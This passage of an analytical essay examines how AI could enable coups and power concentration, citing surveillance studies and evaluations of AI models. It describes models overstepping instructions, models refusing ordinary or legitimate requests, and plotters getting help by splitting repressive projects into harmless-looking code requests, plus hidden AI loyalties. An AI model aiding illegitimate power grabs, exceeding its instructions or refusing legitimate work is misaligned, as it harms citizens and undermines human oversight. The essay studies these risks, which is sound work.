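Many people who want power can't gain it gradually. A colonel can't pass laws, and a president who has just lost an election has no time for a series of small steps. Bolsonaro was in that position in late 2022, and he may have expected prosecution as well. The best alternative to a coup would gain such people nothing or leave them worse off, so better odds of success could lead them to attempt one. AI might change the calculation most for officers, security officials and defeated leaders, if they could get control of it. The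 people best placed to control it, such as presidents and AI executives, tend to have safer ways of gaining power.

A plotter can combine the two strategies. A president might spend years getting AI loyal to him into the army through arguably legal steps, retreating when one failed, and attempt a self-coup only at the end, when most of the risk had gone. By then his position might be worth 8, so he would need a 93% chance of success, but an army that obeyed only him could provide it. Davidson and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they say the most plausible plotters start by seeking much more moderate amounts of power.

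### Hadshar on concentration without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, has since argued that looking only at seizures of power may miss other ways a few people could end up in control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems built by large technology companies, and those systems favour candidates who suit the companies. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best state benefits. A small number of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public hears.

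In Hadshar's scenario, nobody has to take power by force. Hadshar expects wealth to matter more than it does now because AI would let rich people turn money directly into labour. A billionaire today has to find workers with the right skills who are willing to do what he wants, and organisations become harder to manage as they grow. With AI, he could buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI. Ordinary people would lose influence at the same time, because the work they can now withhold would no longer be needed.

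She also worries that the public might not understand what was happening, because technology could change too quickly for people to follow or powerful groups could deliberately spread confusion. Either would make it even harder for opponents to unite against the small, technical changes that Bermeo describes, and so would lower the ejection risk, even if no leader was trying to break the constitution.

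The penalty for failure would often be trivial. A company that lobbied for a law and lost could try again the next year. Davidson and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an AI company grows faster than the rest of the country until it owns most of the economy, perhaps without using violence or breaking the law. The government could try to break up the monopoly, but competition cases often take years. If the government won, the owners would probably lose part of their business but not go to prison.

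Hadshar is still very concerned about coups, and is most worried about a combination of power grabs, unequal wealth and public confusion. If AI never improved beyond today's systems, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the range that history has already seen. Her more extreme predictions depend on AI eventually doing most or all human work and on a small group having much better access to it. If most people could use equally good AI, or governments taxed and shared the gains, the same technology might concentrate power far less.

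### Whether incremental gains would become permanent

Bermeo's view that gradual backsliding is easier to reverse might not hold if governments came to rely on AI. A ruler with automated security forces would have less reason to fear desertions like those that brought down Compaoré. Poland could reinstate its judges because they were still available, but a government that had automated its courts might have no experienced staff to bring back.

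Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that need their citizens' taxes. Davidson and colleagues suggest that taxes on AI companies could also make governments less accountable, because a leader would no longer need a prosperous population to fund the state. Strikes would also be much less effective if AI could replace the strikers.

But software is in some respects easier to change than people. A new president who inherited an AI civil service could give it different instructions in an afternoon, while Poland's post-2023 government had to deal with officials and judges whom its predecessor had appointed. If the systems were loyal to the office, an election could still transfer control of them, although the winner would gain the same dangerous powers. An election might not transfer any control if the systems were loyal to the previous president personally.

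Opponents would also have more reason to fight an early step if they thought its gains would be permanent, whereas they might tolerate it if they expected a second chance. They could therefore resist loyal military robots much more strongly than a change in the rules for appointing judges, perhaps strongly enough to make the slow route too risky.

A leader might respond by making each step look small and reversible. He could begin with AI that only advised officials, then let it handle routine cases, and later cut human staff to save money. He would never have to announce that he was making his power permanent, and he might not have planned to make it so. He could also find it harder to step down if his successor would inherit a surveillance system able to uncover everything he had done.

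## What existing AI systems and surveillance show so far

No documented coup attempt has depended on AI. Yoon sent troops to the National Assembly, and Bolsonaro needed the support of generals who refused to join him. A plotter may have secretly used a chatbot to draft a proclamation, but he would still have needed soldiers to enforce it. The evidence on AI so far comes from government surveillance of citizens and from tests of AI models in which nobody's power was at stake.

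### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied what happened when Chinese police forces bought facial-recognition software. It examined 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. After unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province), the police there bought more of the software in the next quarter. Places that have just had unrest are also more likely to have it again, so simply comparing places with and without the software would be misleading.

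To get around this problem, Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that makes unrest more likely had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in software cut the weather's effect by a quarter, though this estimate is fairly imprecise. A similar increase in both software and high-resolution cameras bought by the police cut it by about half. Software bought by other agencies had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the results simply reflect better-run local governments. Other differences between prefectures could still matter because, unlike the weather, the purchases were under officials' control.

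Police forces that bought software to identify people hired fewer recruits a year later, and more of those recruits worked at desks. This is a modest version of what Davidson and colleagues fear, a state that needs fewer people to stay in control. But officers still have to arrest the people the software identifies.

The unrest in the study consisted of protests, public demands and threats. A coup in Beijing would more likely start among party leaders or generals, and software that helps local police recognize protesters might do little to stop it. Beraja and colleagues also caution that their findings don't mean AI is the main reason for China's stability.

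### Digital repression in other autocracies

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) covers dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. It combines experts' ratings of six practices, such as monitoring social media and shutting down the internet, into an index of digital repression. Many of these practices don't require AI. When a regime's score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%.

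The evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power is weaker. Regimes that used more of it were less likely to collapse, but that result wasn't statistically significant under two other standard methods. Individual regimes also didn't become measurably safer when they increased their digital repression.

Frantz and colleagues did not test the effect on coups separately, and their data included too few coups to show much. They recorded 41 regime collapses in the period, and coups caused only about 9% of those after 2000, or about four. They argue that digital tools also help rulers monitor insiders. For example, the Chinese government often leaves posts about local corruption online to check on local officials. Such posts may help it find corrupt officials, but they are unlikely to expose a disloyal general.

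Increases in digital repression also coincided with increases in torture and political killings. Frantz and colleagues argue that better information helps governments choose whom to attack. In Egypt, for example, the government installed spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures, among others. If rulers treat suspected plotters the same way, surveillance could raise both the risk of detection and the penalty. The study doesn't establish this, because it measured violence against opponents in general.

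Surveillance can also keep a conspiracy from forming. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* (2026) found that surveillance in Kazakhstan increased self-censorship by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The whole effect came from people who followed international news. Senior officers and officials are probably well informed too, and if they become afraid to complain to each other, a plotter will find it harder to guess who would join him. The ruler may also find it harder to learn who is unhappy.

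### What better detection would do to a plot

None of these studies measured how surveillance changes the chance of discovering a coup plot, but even a small change could matter. In the earlier example with ten recruits, raising each one's chance of revealing the plot from 5% to 8% would increase the risk of detection from 40% to 57%. The chance of success would fall from 48% to 35%, which is barely high enough to make the attempt worthwhile for a plotter who risks only exile.

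Surveillance would reduce a small conspiracy's chance of success much less than a large one's. With two recruits and a 90% chance of success if undetected, the overall chance would fall from 81% to 76%, still above the 67% needed by a plotter who risks death. Surveillance could therefore give plotters another reason to replace people with machines.

The ruler controls the surveillance, so a president planning a self-coup has less to fear from it than a colonel does. Surveillance could also help him gather power gradually, because protests can stop incremental steps. If it reduced the ejection risk after each failure from 40% to 30%, a leader's chance of completing ten steps would rise from 21% to 30%. Nobody has tested whether surveillance reduces that risk.

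### The rules that developers publish

An AI company can train its models to refuse to help with a seizure of power. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values it wants them to have. As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes, the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic.

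*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has stated a related aim, that its models should not erode civic participation. This aim applies more obviously to some ways of taking power, such as stopping people from voting, than to others.

Outside researchers can test whether the public model follows such a rule, but not whether someone inside the company has a version without it.

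### How models respond to authoritarian requests

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. He asked the models for help with tasks such as building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation, or hiding a model's safety problems from inspectors. Other language models scored the answers, and he had not yet checked their scores against human judgments.

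Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall spread a request over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted, while DeepSeek complied every time.

The differences almost disappeared when Hall hid the purpose in computer code. He asked for routine changes to software plainly designed for repression, and all five models nearly always made them. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Claude sometimes warned that the code looked troubling, and once refused to improve a program for finding and disrupting dissidents.

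This supports the worry that a plotter could get help by splitting his project into harmless-looking requests. But Hall's tests involved short tasks, and none of the models had to keep a conspiracy going for months. Fixing a bug in a surveillance database is also a small part of what it would take to seize a government.

Later models may do better. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had begun to use his test to train and evaluate Claude, and that Opus 4.8 had performed better on it. But training on a test makes a high score less informative, because a model can learn to recognize that kind of request without getting better at spotting unfamiliar ones.

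### Who gets refused when asking for power

Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on a much broader range of requests. Of these, 576 requests in English involved power in settings such as workplaces, markets and governments, and none specified how the user wanted to get it. Another 192 requests served as controls, which shifted no power but were of types that models often refuse. The table gives the average refusal rates.

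| What the user wants | Refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something that shifts no power (control) | 20.3% |

The models that Martorell and colleagues tested were more cautious when more people stood to lose power, but on average they still gave some help with over half the requests to take power from a society. The researchers counted partial help as help and switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. The requests also left out the guns and illegal orders that would make a real coup easier to recognize, so models might more often refuse an open request for help with a coup.

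The average refusal rate is a poor guide to what a plotter could get, because he needs only one capable model that will help him and would presumably try several. Across all the requests involving power, refusal rates ranged from 1% for the least cautious model to 35% for the most cautious.

Across all these requests, models refused dominant users only slightly more often than newcomers, and the difference was too small to detect for any single type of request. An incumbent seeking more power would therefore get nearly as much help as an outsider.

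When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse a request that shifted power roughly doubled. A plotter whose AI agents asked other companies' models for help might therefore meet more refusals than if he made the requests himself, unless he told the agents to pretend to be human.

### Refusals that protect the people in power

A refusal can also help a ruler who took power illegitimately. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), 18 versions of AI models refused about 75% of requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In more than half of those refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. After a successful coup, models like these might refuse to help people evade the new government's decrees.

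Models are also less willing to criticize repressive governments. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content. The models refused 14% of requests for material criticizing governments and leaders in countries that allow free expression, and 34% in countries whose governments restrict it.

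Restrictions on organizing matter more for a coup, because both carrying one out and resisting it require people to coordinate. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. Refusals depended more on whether a request would help people act together than on whether it favoured the government, and the models even refused some requests to organize peaceful pro-government demonstrations.

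A model that won't help people organize could hinder both a plotter and the crowds who might stop him. The protests that brought down Compaoré needed organizers too. Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refused most often weren't the hardest to get around, so a determined plotter might find a way past a refusal that stops an ordinary protester.

### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

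A model's willingness to help is of limited use to a plotter who can't rely on the result. The tests by Hall and by Martorell and colleagues measured whether models would help, but not whether an AI agent would follow its instructions throughout a long task.

An AI agent that did more than it was told could ruin a coup. An agent told to study a ministry's network might break in too early and alert the defenders. Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a mistake that exposes the plot. If their mistakes are independent, the risk of exposure is 63%, higher than with ten human recruits. If the agents are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes in the same circumstances, the risk could be much closer to 1%, but a single fault could then affect all of them on the day of the coup.

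An AI agent that exceeds its instructions may still be competent. It might help a plotter by doing things its developer had forbidden, but the plotter couldn't count on it to respect his own limits either.

Researchers are also studying whether AI models could hide loyalties of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe, but no known coup attempt has involved such a model.

### Whether better hacking shrinks the group a plotter needs

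In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. Some people concerned about AI-enabled coups argued that such models reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a state at a critical moment. A few plotters might cut communications or disable computer systems without recruiting skilled hackers.

AI hacking could plausibly help coup plotters cause disruption. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. With a capable hacking model, the Spanish plotters of 1981 might have cut off the king's telephone without help from anyone inside the telephone company.

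It is much less convincing as a claim about taking power, because most of the people in a conventional coup aren't hackers. Suppose a plot needs twenty recruits, each with a 5% chance of revealing it, and AI replaces six who would have attacked computer systems. The risk of detection falls from 64% to 51%, but the plotter still needs fourteen people for tasks such as commanding troops and holding buildings. Hacking could replace many more of them if armies came to depend on autonomous weapons that an intruder could take over.

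Shutting down communication networks can also hurt coup plotters, because it makes it harder for them to persuade other units that the coup has already succeeded. Tanks gave soldiers more force too, yet countries with more mechanized armies had fewer coup attempts.

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic gave companies including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Early access helps them only if they make the repairs before attackers get comparable tools. It also leaves a private company to decide who receives protection first, and makes that company a target for anyone planning a coup.

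The tests of Mythos measured whether it could break into computer systems. Nobody has measured how many fewer people a plot would need with that ability, or whether soldiers and officials would obey plotters who used it to cause disruption.
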